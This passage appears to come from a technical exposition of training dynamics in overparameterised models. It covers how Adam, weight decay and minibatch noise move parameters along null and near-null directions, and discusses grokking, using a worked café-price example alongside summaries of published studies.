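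The argument holds for any training method whose steps stay in the span of the feature vectors. A gradient computed on a random subset of the examples is still a weighted sum of feature vectors, so it stays in the span. *Momentum*, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, does too, because its steps are weighted sums of past gradients. Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2026), in *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime*, prove that two other common variants reach the same exact fit as gradient descent. One divides the gradient by roughly its own length, and the other shortens it whenever it exceeds a set length. Both rescale the gradient without changing its direction.

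Adam leaves the span. It keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. At the first step the two averages are based on a single gradient, so their sizes cancel and every parameter moves by almost exactly η. In the café, the gradient at zero is −(1, 1.5, 2.5), so gradient descent moves along (1, 1.5, 2.5), but Adam moves along

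(1, 1, 1) = (2/3, 2/3, 4/3) + (1/3, 1/3, −1/3)

The last vector is a third of the null direction (1, 1, −1). The receipts give no information about this part of the step, which arises only because Adam adjusts each price separately.

Suppose each price moves by the same tiny amount at every step, in whichever direction lowers the loss. This rule is roughly Adam without the running averages. Starting from zero, all three prices rise to £1, where the total for coffee and juice is right. The bun and the juice then keep rising, while the coffee falls to offset the juice, until the coffee is £0.50, the bun £1.50 and the juice £1.50. Of all the solutions that fit both receipts exactly, this one has the smallest maximum price. It equals the minimum-norm solution plus one sixth of (1, 1, −1).

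Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, had already reported that methods of this kind often reach very different solutions from gradient descent when a model has more parameters than its data can determine. Ghane and colleagues show that the solution can also depend on the learning rate. In their example, the exact fits are the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 0 and training starts at (1, 1). Gradient descent ends at (0.4, −0.2) for any stable learning rate. They replace the gradient with the gradient plus a copy of it in which every coordinate is 1 closer to zero. For η between about 0.093 and 0.13, training then ends at

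(0.4 + 0.4η, −0.2 − 0.2η)

They find the same kind of dependence numerically for a simplified version of Adam, both in this example and with 100 examples and 200 parameters. They also prove that, under their conditions, the total distance travelled is at most a constant times the distance gradient descent would travel. So if the starting point is close to an exact fit, as it may be in fine-tuning, these methods cannot end up far from where they started.

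Adam can drift along a null direction only if the direction mixes several parameters. If the direction involves only one parameter, such as the price of an item that appears on no receipt, that parameter's gradient is always zero and Adam doesn't change it. If the customer estimated the amounts of (1, 1, 2), (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −1) in the price list, instead of the prices themselves, the amount of (1, 1, −1) would be a single parameter, and Adam would leave it unchanged.

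### When the Jacobian turns

The gradient of a network's squared loss is Jᵀe/n, where J is the Jacobian, e is the vector of errors and n is the number of training examples. Each step of gradient descent is therefore at right angles to the null directions of J at that step. But J changes as the parameters move, so a direction that is null at one step may be constrained at a later one.

The product model ab with target 1 shows how this happens. At (1, 0) the Jacobian (b, a) is (0, 1). Changing a has no effect on the output because b is zero, so a is a null direction and the first step changes only b. Once b is positive, a affects the output and changes too. With very small steps, training ends at about (1.27, 0.79). A linear model with the initial Jacobian would keep a at 1.

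In the limit of infinitely small steps, known as *gradient flow*, the product model retains a different property of the starting point. With e = ab − 1, a changes at the rate −eb and b at the rate −ea, so a² − b² changes at the rate

2a(−eb) − 2b(−ea) = 0

The end point must therefore have the same a² − b² as the starting point and satisfy ab = 1. From (2, 1), where a² − b² is 3, gradient flow ends at about (1.82, 0.55). The nearest exact fit is about (1.87, 0.54), so the rule for linear models holds only approximately. Each finite step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²e², which makes little difference if the steps are small. An update rule that moves both parameters by equal amounts keeps a − b constant, and from (2, 1) it ends at about (1.62, 0.62).

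In larger networks, directions can stay almost inactive until others have grown. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, studied a two-layer linear network with 30 inputs that varied far more along one direction than along the others. All the weights started close to zero, and each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weights, so the loss barely changed at first. The weights then grew quickly along the direction in which inputs and targets were correlated. The weights along another input direction began to grow only after this, correcting the remaining error. The weights for the other 28 input directions never grew beyond their initial scale, even though all the inputs varied and there were 10,000 examples.

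For a model that multiplies two matrices, W = UVᵀ, gradient flow conserves the matrix UᵀU − VᵀV, as Devender Singh (2026) notes in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*. Rotating U and V together changes neither W nor the loss, and gradient descent behaves the same way from every rotated start, but Adam does not. In a transformer, the scores that determine how much each position attends to the others depend on the query and key matrices only through their product. Singh trained two copies of a transformer that differed only by a rotation of these matrices, so they began as the same function. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and at the end of training their query–key products differed by 56%.

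Singh also compared nine training methods on recovering a 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 from about 460 measurements. The matrix has 1,600 entries, so the measurements leave more than 1,100 null directions. Every run of the four methods that do not depend on the choice of axes came closer to the true matrix than any run of the five that adjust coordinates separately. The pattern was less clear in tests on matrices of up to 256 by 256. Shampoo, one of the four, did worse than Adam for most matrix sizes when a stabilising constant was fixed, and signum, one of the five, recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its learning rate fell slowly enough. Being independent of the choice of axes is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for finding the true matrix.

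In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) trained a network with 4,810 parameters to classify small images of handwritten digits. They computed the derivative of every final parameter with respect to every initial one, which shows how much training stretches or shrinks a small change to the initial parameters. In a linear model, this factor is about e^(−ληt), so it is 1 in a null direction, where λ = 0. In about 3,000 directions in their network, the factor was extremely close to 1 and training preserved the direction of the change. In about 500 directions, training magnified the change, which gradient descent with a stable learning rate cannot do in a linear model.

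The frozen directions were similar across different random starts and even with shuffled labels, but they almost disappeared when Belrose and Scherlis trained on random noise instead of digits. This suggests they result mainly from a lack of variation in the images. The rank bound cannot explain them, because even half of the data set's 1,797 images could supply more than 4,810 constraints.

### Does learning happen in a tiny subspace?

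Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that a network's gradient soon lies almost entirely along the few directions of highest curvature. There were about as many of these directions as classes, ten in most of their experiments. The space they span changed little over the rest of training, whereas the space spanned by the next ten eigenvectors of the Hessian kept changing. To leading order, a gradient step lowers the loss by the learning rate η times the squared length of the gradient, so the component in the high-curvature space, which has nearly all of that length, should produce nearly all of the decrease. Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning may take place mostly in this small space.

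They illustrated the idea with a two-class model that has 2d parameters and, in effect, only two distinct examples. Two directions have positive curvature and the other 2d − 2 are null, so the gradient must lie in the span of the first two. But unlike a real network, this model has no near-null directions.

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested the suggestion in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained networks on images and on sentences until the gradient lay mostly in the top directions, then split each later step into two parts. When they kept only the part in the top directions, the loss stopped falling. When they removed that part and kept the rest, training worked as well as before, although they had discarded most of each step. One of the networks was only 53% accurate at the switch, so its accuracy could still improve a lot.

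Song and colleagues explain this with the loss ½(1000x² + y²). At (0.01, 0.5) the gradient is (10, 0.5), which points almost entirely along x, but x accounts for only 0.05 of the total loss of 0.175. Moving along x can't remove the rest, and the random sampling of examples keeps pushing x away from zero. With η = 0.0001, the error in x halves in about seven steps, while the error in y takes about 6,900, so long-term progress depends on y. When they switched to gradients computed on all the examples, the alignment with the top directions disappeared almost at once. It returned at learning rates near the stability limit, but even then, steps confined to the top directions made no progress.

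The café's third receipt, for a coffee, a bun and 1.9 glasses of juice, shows how a near-null direction differs from a null one. Suppose its total is £4.90, which agrees with the true prices of £1, £2 and £1. Starting from zero with η = 0.5, the estimates are about £0.37, £1.37 and £1.66 after 50 steps. The loss has fallen from 6.2 to 0.0002 and every predicted total is within 3 pence, but the estimated price of coffee is still 63 pence too low. The remaining error lies almost entirely along the direction with curvature 0.0004. It halves about every 3,600 steps, so the estimates slowly approach the true prices. Without the third receipt, the loss would have no slope along that direction, and training would stay at £0.33, £1.33 and £1.67.

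In the café example, hardly any loss is left by this stage. But a network can have millions of near-null directions, and Meterez and colleagues' measurements of a language model suggest that the reductions in loss still possible along them can add up.

Other experiments support Song and colleagues' result. *There is a Singularity in the Loss Landscape* (2022) had already reported that steps along the top directions left the average loss unchanged or raised it, while steps along the rest consistently lowered it. In *BSFA* (2025), changing the size of steps outside the top directions markedly affected training speed, while changing the size of steps along them had little effect. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports that the finding also holds when several machines train separately and periodically average their parameters.

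The top directions still matter for stability. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), networks trained from the start without steps in those directions often diverged at larger learning rates. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* (2026) argues that movement in the top directions mainly affects the curvature there rather than the decrease in loss.

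Song and colleagues also suggest why momentum and Adam train networks quickly. For each step, they calculated the learning rate that plain gradient descent would have needed to move equally far along the gradient. The table gives averages over the first 1,000 steps of training a small transformer to sort sentences into two classes.

| Method | Learning rate set | Effective rate, top two directions | Effective rate, other directions |
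| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.083 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.47 |
| Adam | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 2.7 |

The momentum setting was 0.9, so a gradient that points the same way for many steps builds up to ten times its original effect, while one that keeps changing sign mostly cancels. This speeds up progress along directions of low curvature, but not along null directions in a linear model, where the gradient is zero.

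Weights can still move mostly within a small subspace, even if it is not the subspace of highest curvature. Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, proved such a result for two-layer networks with small initial weights, a fixed second layer and inputs that vary equally in all directions. With k outputs and as many hidden units as inputs, most of the change in the first layer's weight matrix occurs in a 2k-by-2k block when the matrix is written in axes determined by the initial weights and the first gradient. For 32 inputs and four outputs, the block contains 64 of the matrix's 1,024 entries.

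This happens because a network with small weights is nearly linear, so its first gradient has rank at most about k. Many directions outside the block are close to null because changes in the hidden layer affect only k outputs. Others have positive curvature, but their small initial values are already close to values that fit the data. The slope λu is small if either the curvature or the error is small, so a lack of movement along a direction does not prove that it is null. In experiments, Xu and colleagues found roughly the same behaviour in deeper networks and with momentum and Adam, but considerably more movement outside the block with ReLU.

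Belrose and Scherlis tried training a network in the frozen directions alone, but it made no progress until they allowed about 4,000 of the 4,810 dimensions, including many that were not frozen. Training in only the directions that were not frozen worked essentially as well as training in all of them. This can seem to contradict Song and colleagues' result because the two papers define "bulk" differently. Belrose and Scherlis use it for the frozen directions, while Song and colleagues use it for everything outside the top few directions, including near-null directions along which the loss can keep falling.

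## Weight decay along null directions

Without weight decay, gradient descent never changes the null part of a linear model's parameters. Weight decay pulls every parameter towards zero whatever the data, so it gradually shrinks that part to zero. The model then fits the data quickly but keeps moving for much longer along directions that do not affect the fit.

### Two time scales

The weight decay penalty adds α to the curvature λ along each eigenvector. It moves the minimum along that eigenvector to λ/(λ + α) times the value that best fits the data, the same ratio that appears in the effective dimension. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − η(λ + α). In a null direction λ = 0, so the minimum is at zero and each step multiplies the weights' component in that direction by 1 − ηα.

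If training time is the number of steps multiplied by η, the distance falls by a factor of about 2.7 in a time of 1/(λ + α), the *time constant*. For the café's two receipts and α = 0.01, the time constants are:

| Direction (coffee, bun, juice) | Curvature with penalty | Time constant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 2) | 1.51 | 0.66 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 0.51 | 1.96 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 0.01 | 100 |

Suppose the customer again starts from the strange guess (1, 1, −1), with η = 0.1:

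| Steps | Coffee | Bun | Juice | Totals on the receipts | One of each item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | £1.00 | £1.00 | −£1.00 | £0.00 and £0.00 | £1.00 |
| 100 | £1.25 | £2.22 | £0.75 | £2.00 and £2.97 | £4.22 |
| 1,000 | £0.71 | £1.69 | £1.29 | £1.99 and £2.97 | £3.68 |
| 5,000 | £0.34 | £1.32 | £1.65 | £1.99 and £2.97 | £3.32 |

After 100 steps, the predicted totals are within 3 pence of the receipts. From then on they change by less than a penny, but the predicted total for one of each item falls by 90 pence. It passes the true total of £4 after about 370 steps and ends up 69 pence too low, a larger error than at step 100. Of the price lists that fit the receipts, weight decay leads to the one with the smallest sum of squared prices, which is not the café's true list.

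Gradient descent from zero without weight decay ends at £0.33, £1.33 and £1.67, within 2 pence of the values the penalised run converges to. This gap vanishes as α shrinks, provided that training always runs to convergence. If α shrinks to zero while the number of steps stays fixed, the run from (1, 1, −1) instead approaches the run without weight decay from the same point, which ends at (4/3, 7/3, 2/3). The result therefore depends on the order of the two limits, and the difference is exactly the initial null part, (1, 1, −1).

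The café's third receipt adds a near-null direction with curvature 0.0004. At α = 0.01, this direction has a time constant of about 96, so it behaves almost like a null one.

Erasing a null component changes predictions on new data only if new examples vary along it. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, therefore separates null directions of C that are also null for the population covariance Σ from those that are null only because the sample is small. The slow decay along (1, 1, −1) changes the predicted price of many orders if customers buy each item independently, but it changes none if every coffee and every bun comes with one glass of juice and juice is not sold separately.

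### Momentum and Adam

Weight decay can be added to the loss as a penalty, which makes the pull towards zero part of the gradient, or applied separately by subtracting ηα times each parameter at every step, which is called *decoupled weight decay*. The two methods are identical under plain gradient descent but differ under momentum, which accumulates the penalty's gradient along with the rest. Kim shows that with momentum β and weak decay, a null component has a time constant of about (1 − β)/(ηα) steps if the penalty is in the loss, and 1/(ηα) if the decay is decoupled. In the café example with β = 0.9, these are about 90 steps and 1,000 steps.

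With Adam, the effect of weight decay along a null direction depends on how the decay is applied. Suppose θ is the price of an item that appears on no receipt, so the data don't constrain it. If the penalty is in the loss, the gradient for θ is only αθ. Adam divides this gradient by its own typical size, so θ moves towards zero by roughly η per step, almost regardless of α. *AdamW*, the version of Adam with decoupled decay, instead multiplies θ by 1 − ηα at each step, which restores the time constant of 1/(ηα) steps. With η = 0.0003 and α = 0.1, which are typical values for language models, the time constant is about 33,000 steps.

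Even with decoupled weight decay, the null part need not settle at zero, because Adam's steps towards fitting the data can have a null component and weight decay keeps creating small errors for Adam to correct. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) proves that when AdamW converges under full-batch gradients, it minimises the loss subject to a limit on the size of the largest parameter. The limit is 1/α, because weight decay shrinks a parameter of that size by η per step, which is about as much as Adam can add. At α = 0.01, the café's prices need only stay below £100. Many exact fits satisfy this constraint, so it does not by itself select the minimum-norm one.

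### Along the curved valley

In the product model, with output ab and target 1, gradient flow without weight decay conserves a² − b². Weight decay adds −αa and −αb to the rates of change, and a² − b² then changes at the rate

−2α(a² − b²)

The difference a² − b² shrinks to zero with time constant 1/(2α), regardless of the error. From (2, 1) with α = 0.01, the parameters first move to about (1.82, 0.55), where the product ab is close to 1. They are near (1.30, 0.77) by time 50 and near (1.11, 0.90) by time 100, and they end just short of (1, 1). The sum a + b never changes sign, so parameters that start with a negative sum end near (−1, −1).

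At (1.82, 0.55), weight decay pulls the parameters towards the origin. Part of this pull points across the valley and lowers the product ab until the resulting small error balances it. The loss is flat along the valley floor, so the rest of the pull moves the parameters along the hyperbola until they reach a point nearest the origin. Decay with α of 1 or more removes the valley, and the penalised loss is then lowest at a = b = 0, where the model outputs zero.

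Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that the same two phases occur much more generally. They assume that the loss is smooth and that the unpenalised gradient flow stays bounded and ends on a smooth surface of minima, where the positive curvatures of the loss stay above some fixed value. As α tends to zero, the penalised path follows the unpenalised one over any fixed length of time. At times of order 1/α, it moves along the surface in the direction that shortens the parameter vector θ fastest. Its velocity is −α times the projection of θ onto the null space of the Hessian. In a linear model the surface is flat and the path ends at the minimum-norm solution, but on a curved surface it may end at only a local minimum of the norm.

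In one experiment, a model of the form UVᵀ had to fill in a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3 from half its entries. U and V each had ten columns, though three would have been enough, and α was 0.001. The training loss fell to nearly zero by time 1, but the missing entries were wrong and UVᵀ had too many large singular values, which measure the strengths of a matrix's independent components. From around time 100 all but three of the singular values shrank, and by time 10,000 the model had recovered the true matrix. Minimising the norm helps here because the smallest factors that produce a given matrix have a squared norm proportional to the sum of its singular values, and keeping this sum small favours low rank.

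### How long to train

Researchers had measured the slow time scale before they had this theory. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L₂ regularization*, trained image classifiers that could fit all their training data. Under plain stochastic gradient descent, the number of steps needed to reach the best test accuracy was roughly

c/(ηα)

over six orders of magnitude of ηα, where c depends on the data and the architecture. If the number of steps was fixed, accuracy fell when α was too small. If the number of steps grew as 1/α, accuracy levelled off instead. They used this to choose α cheaply. Two passes through the data with a large α gave an estimate of c, which then predicted the best α for a long run to within a factor of ten.

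The first explanation they considered was the one above. After a little training the smallest curvature is close to zero, weight decay raises it to about α, and convergence takes a time of about 1/α. They found this insufficient because accuracy sometimes peaked before convergence and then declined. They reported no such peak in linear models, but the café has one at around step 370, because the true prices have a null part of their own and the customer's null part passes through the correct value on its way to zero. A peak is therefore compatible with the first explanation, but it means that c depends on where training starts and on the right answer.

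### Grokking as norm minimisation

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues gave the name *grokking* to a jump in test accuracy that comes long after a network has fitted its training data. Their networks learned arithmetic such as addition modulo 97, in which sums wrap around to zero at 97, from a fraction of the possible pairs. Two separate time scales are enough to produce such a delay, even in a linear model. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves this for gradient descent with weight decay of strength α when the answers follow an exact linear rule, the starting weights are random and there are more parameters than examples. The time needed to fit the training data has a bound that does not depend on α, while the time needed to predict new data well grows as 1/α.

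In their standard experiment, with 1,000 weights, 100 examples, η = 1 and α = 0.0001, the formulas guarantee a fit within about 1,500 steps and rule out a test error below 0.01 before about step 12,000. This test error target is lenient, because the true answers have a mean square of only 0.001 and a model that always answered zero would meet it. Most of the late improvement comes from weight decay removing the random predictions caused by the initial weights. The theorem also covers harder targets, but it then requires many more examples.

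A network that learns modular addition has to do more than forget its starting point. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, argues that after the fit, it minimises the norm of its weights on the zero-loss set, and that this produces the general solution. The theory assumes squared loss, gradient flow, at least nk parameters, an attainable exact fit and a weight decay that tends to zero. The outputs must also have p − nk + 1 continuous derivatives, which excludes ReLU. The argument then has three steps:

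1. A path that starts on the zero-loss set stays as close to it as desired if α is small enough. Gradient flow never increases the penalised loss, so the training loss can never exceed the initial value of the penalty, which is proportional to α.
2. For almost every list of training answers, the Jacobian has full rank everywhere on the zero-loss set. This follows from Sard's theorem, as in Cooper's work.
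3. Near the set, the gradient of the training loss is almost at right angles to it. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and any direction along the set is at most a constant times the distance from the set.

Weight decay holds the parameters at a distance from the set roughly proportional to α. The loss gradient there is also proportional to α, but by the third step its component along the set is proportional to α². Weight decay's component along the set is proportional to α, so it determines the movement along the set when α is small.

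Musat's simplest example uses the same data as the café's first receipt: a linear model with two weights learns from one example, 1 + 1 = 2. Starting from (−1, 1), the weights quickly reach (0, 2), which fits the example, and then move along the valley of exact fits to (1, 1), which adds any two numbers correctly. A version with three weights learns from 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. From each of four starting points, the weights go first to the plane on which they sum to 3 and then straight across it to (1, 1, 1). The model learns to add because the weights for addition happen to have the smallest norm of any that fit the example. If the true rule had been "three times the first number", the example and the training run would have been the same, and the model would have learned the wrong rule.

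The evidence that small norm leads to the right rule for modular addition comes from experiments. Musat trained five small ReLU networks on addition modulo 11 and compared their movement with the direction along the zero-loss set that reduces the norm fastest. The two agreed best during the jump in test performance. A second experiment replaced training with a simulation of a two-layer network. At every step, the output weights were the smallest that fit the training data exactly, and the first layer moved to reduce the total norm. On addition modulo 37, the training loss was zero throughout, while test accuracy stayed at chance for 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. During that time the first layer arranged the numbers on circles, as earlier studies had found in networks that generalise on this task. The simulation assumes that the output weights adjust instantly, which real ones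 do not, but it shows that norm minimisation alone can produce both the delay in generalisation and the circular representation.

### Weight decay and changing features

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, describe the slow phase in terms of the features instead of the norm. They follow the *neural tangent kernel*, K = JJᵀ, where J is the network's Jacobian. K is the network's counterpart to the Gram matrix ΦΦᵀ. Weight decay always leaves some training error, and the unfitted fraction of the target is largest along the eigenvectors of K with the smallest eigenvalues. This error keeps changing J after the fit. In directions relevant to the task, the error strengthens K while weight decay weakens it.

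The product model shows both effects. Its K is the single number a² + b², which changes at the rate

−4ab(ab − 1) − 2α(a² + b²)

The first term is positive when the product is slightly below 1. At (1.82, 0.55) with α = 0.01, it is about 0.022 and the second term is −0.072, so K falls. The two terms balance near (1, 1), where K is close to 2. Without the first term, K would shrink to zero and the model would lose its fit. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari derived that outcome for infinitely wide networks, where the error has no effect on the kernel and weight decay eventually reduces every output to zero.

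For small α and squared loss, the spectral account and norm minimisation describe the same movement. The loss gradient from the remaining error cancels the part of weight decay that would push the weights off the zero-loss set, so they move along the set in the direction that reduces their norm. On a curved set, this movement changes the Jacobian and therefore the features. Musat's simulation has no training error, but keeping the fit exact affects the first layer in the same way as the small error does in ordinary training.

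Linear models with fixed features also have a delay proportional to 1/(ηα), so, as Pracher and colleagues point out, such a delay cannot show whether features change. Two of their experiments give more direct evidence. In a network learning addition modulo 97, periodic structure in the kernel kept strengthening long after training accuracy levelled off. They also trained 40 pairs of networks. For the first 3,000 of 30,000 steps, one network in each pair had an extra loss term that pushed its kernel towards that of an already trained network. These networks reached 50% test accuracy after about 13,500 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for the others.

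This is good evidence that features matter for the delay in such networks. It counts against explanations in which the kernel stays fixed, but not against norm minimisation on a curved set, which also changes the kernel. A sharper test of fixed features would be to freeze the Jacobian once the network has fitted its data, then continue training the resulting linear model with weight decay. If test accuracy still jumped, the decay of an initial null component would be enough to explain the jump.

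When weight decay is strong, the spectral theory goes beyond norm minimisation by predicting a level of α above which task-relevant features cannot grow enough for good test accuracy. It also predicts that delays lengthen as α approaches this level from below. Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 networks with different learning rates and weight decays, and the boundary between memorising and grokking had roughly the predicted shape. But they adjusted several constants to match that boundary. In the fitted curve, the feature strength at the start of the slow phase and the strength needed for grokking differ by only 0.03%, so the match provides little evidence about how much the features grow.

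Grokking also does not require the Euclidean norm to fall. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), networks trained with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of their weights grokked modular addition while their Euclidean norm rose. The Euclidean norm is therefore not a general measure of a network's progress, though the result is consistent with slow movement along the zero-loss set towards a smaller penalty.

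### Grokking without weight decay

Experiments agree that the amount of weight decay matters a great deal. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs on addition modulo 97 at each of eight settings:

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean steps to grok |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0 of 10 each | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
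| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – |

As weight decay rises from 0.1 to 1.0, the time falls sixfold, less than the tenfold drop that 1/α predicts. By the same rule, a run at 0.01 would need more than 100,000 steps, so the runs at low weight decay may have failed only because training stopped too early. The failures at 5.0 resemble the collapse of the product model under strong decay.

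Some networks grok without weight decay. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network with 12,000 parameters trained on addition modulo 10 grokked in two of ten runs without weight decay and in nine of ten with weight decay of 0.1. The erasure of null components cannot explain those two runs, because nothing erases these components without weight decay.

Slow progress along a near-null direction is one possible cause of grokking. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a classifier in which one weak feature determines the label and up to several hundred others are pure noise. The weight on the weak feature is a product of two parameters, as in the product model. When there are slightly fewer noise features than examples, the noise can quickly fit nearly all the training labels. Because it cannot fit them exactly, the loss still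 has some slope, and the classifier slowly comes to rely on the weak feature. Test accuracy reaches 95% long after training accuracy is high, with squared loss and no weight decay. This example shows that squared loss by itself does not rule out grokking. Boursier and colleagues had written that, to their knowledge, grokking in regression requires weight decay, which holds when grokking comes from the erasure of null components.

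Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so a classifier that gets every training example right can keep lowering it by enlarging its scores, even without weight decay. Boursier and colleagues note that grokking occurs in such classifiers, but later and less sharply than with weight decay. Their theorem does not apply to this case because the weights grow without bound.

Weight decay can also prevent grokking. If Gning and Dohmatob's classifier has more noise features than examples, it can fit the training labels exactly using noise alone. The only useful feature is weak, so using it requires large weights. When it is weak enough, fitting the labels with noise gives a smaller norm. Weight decay then gradually removes the useful feature from the classifier, and test accuracy falls to chance (50%).

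## Noise, large steps and movement along the zero-loss set

Most training runs compute the gradient at each step on a random sample of B of the n examples, called a *minibatch*, as in *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD). Each step follows the full gradient plus a random error, the minibatch noise. In a linear model, this noise cannot move the parameters along a null direction. In a network, it makes the parameters fluctuate across the zero-loss set, and because the set is curved, these fluctuations slowly push the parameters along it. Large steps can also push the parameters along the set, even without noise.

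### Minibatch noise in a linear model

Minibatch and full gradients both lie in the span of the feature vectors, so the difference between them has no component along a null direction.

In the café with two receipts, the errors are −2 and −3 when all prices are zero. The two single-receipt gradients are (−2, 0, −2) and (0, −3, −3), and their average is (−1, −1.5, −2.5). A minibatch of one receipt therefore has noise of (−1, 1.5, 0.5) or the negative of this, and both are at right angles to the null direction (1, 1, −1). With η = 0.1, two steps can end in four places:

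| Receipts used | Coffee | Bun | Juice | Coffee + bun − juice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, then second | £0.20 | £0.28 | £0.48 | 0 |
| Second, then first | £0.17 | £0.30 | £0.47 | 0 |
| First twice | £0.36 | £0.00 | £0.36 | 0 |
| Second twice | £0.00 | £0.54 | £0.54 | 0 |

The prices depend on the draw, but their null part stays at zero.

Let gᵢ be the gradient on example i and g the average of all n gradients. For minibatches of one example, the covariance of the noise is

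D = (1/n) ∑ᵢ (gᵢ − g)(gᵢ − g)ᵀ

For B examples drawn with replacement, the covariance of the minibatch gradient is D/B, where D is the covariance of the per-example gradients gᵢ about their mean g. Like the covariance of centred features, D has rank at most n − 1, because the deviations gᵢ − g sum to zero. Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru (2021) note in *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization* that the noise is therefore absent from at least one direction in which the loss is curved, as well as from all the null directions. This limit doesn't grow with the number of outputs, because each example still has only one gradient. If the two receipts also show calories, they constrain four directions, but the noise at any moment lies along a single line.

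At an exact fit every error is zero, so every gᵢ is zero and the noise vanishes. If the data contradict each other, no exact fit exists and the noise persists. Suppose a third receipt shows another coffee and juice for £2.20. The best fit predicts £2.10 for both receipts. From there, a step on the £2 receipt lowers the prices of coffee and juice by a penny each, and a step on the £2.20 receipt raises them by a penny each. The two prices fluctuate indefinitely, but the null part of the price list never changes.

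Classifiers trained with cross-entropy have a permanent source of noise, even when their data are consistent. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) point out in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that the gradients on all the examples vanish only in the limit of infinite weights. In a linear classifier, this noise also stays in the span of the feature vectors.

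### Equal noise in every direction

Noise from another source need not respect the span. Privacy-preserving training, for example, deliberately adds random numbers to every coordinate of the gradient. Bradley and colleagues add such noise for a mathematical reason. Their formula for the long-run distribution of the parameters requires the inverse of D, which doesn't exist when p is greater than n. In the notation used here, their modified SGD is

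θ ← θ − η(minibatch gradient + αθ) + √(ηT) β w

where w is a vector of independent random numbers with variance 1 and β is the strength of the added noise. The ratio T = η/B is called the *temperature*, by analogy with physics.

Along a null direction the minibatch gradient is zero. If V is the variance of the parameters in that direction, each step changes it to

(1 − ηα)²V + ηTβ²

Without weight decay, V grows by ηTβ² at every step and never stops growing. With weight decay it settles at the value that a step leaves unchanged:

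V = Tβ²/(2α − ηα²) ≈ Tβ²/(2α)

Bradley and colleagues give Tβ/α in an informal passage, but this result doesn't follow from their diffusion equation. Even if β there means the variance of the added noise rather than its standard deviation, the result is too large by a factor of two.

Suppose the customer uses both receipts at every step, with η = 0.1, and adds noise with a standard deviation of one penny in every direction. The standard deviations of the estimates are then:

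| Direction | Curvature | After 100 steps | After 10,000 steps | Long run with α = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 2) | 3/2 | 1.9p | 1.9p | 1.9p |
| (1, −1, 0) | 1/2 | 3.2p | 3.2p | 3.2p |
| (1, 1, −1) | 0 | 10p | £1.00 | 22p |

For small steps, the long-run variance is proportional to 1/(λ + α). The data therefore reduce the variance by a fraction λ/(λ + α) relative to a null direction, where λ = 0. Summing this fraction over all directions gives the effective dimension.

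Without the added noise, weight decay shrinks the null part to zero and nothing spreads it out again. Bradley and colleagues describe this for the case where the null directions are the same everywhere. For networks, where the null directions change with the parameters, they tried to adapt their formula to β = 0 and found that the result was not a steady state.

### Diffusion in near-null directions

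Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, seem at first to contradict the linear result. They conclude that the variance keeps growing in nearly flat directions under ordinary minibatch noise. Their calculation follows one eigenvector of the Hessian near a point where the average gradient is zero. Let d be the variance of the minibatch gradient along that eigenvector, and h the mean square of the minibatch's own curvature there. Under simplifying assumptions, each step changes the variance of the parameters from V to

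(1 − 2ηλ + η²h)V + η²d

Starting from zero, the variance after t steps is

V_t = ηd × (1 − (1 − 2ηλ + η²h)^t) / (2λ − ηh)

The variance produced by gradient noise levels off in a direction of high curvature. When the curvature λ is so small that ηλt is far below 1, the variance is approximately η²dt, which grows in proportion to the number of steps t.

This growth requires d to be positive. In a null direction of a linear model, every minibatch has zero slope and zero curvature, so d and h are zero and V_t stays at zero. Ignashin and colleagues replace d with κ(λ + ε), where κ is a constant fitted to measurements and ε is a small number added to handle negative eigenvalues. At λ = 0, the growth their formula predicts comes entirely from ε. The result therefore applies to directions with little curvature and a little residual noise. They note that diffusion in each such direction is very slow,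 but that there are so many of them that separate runs still drift noticeably apart.

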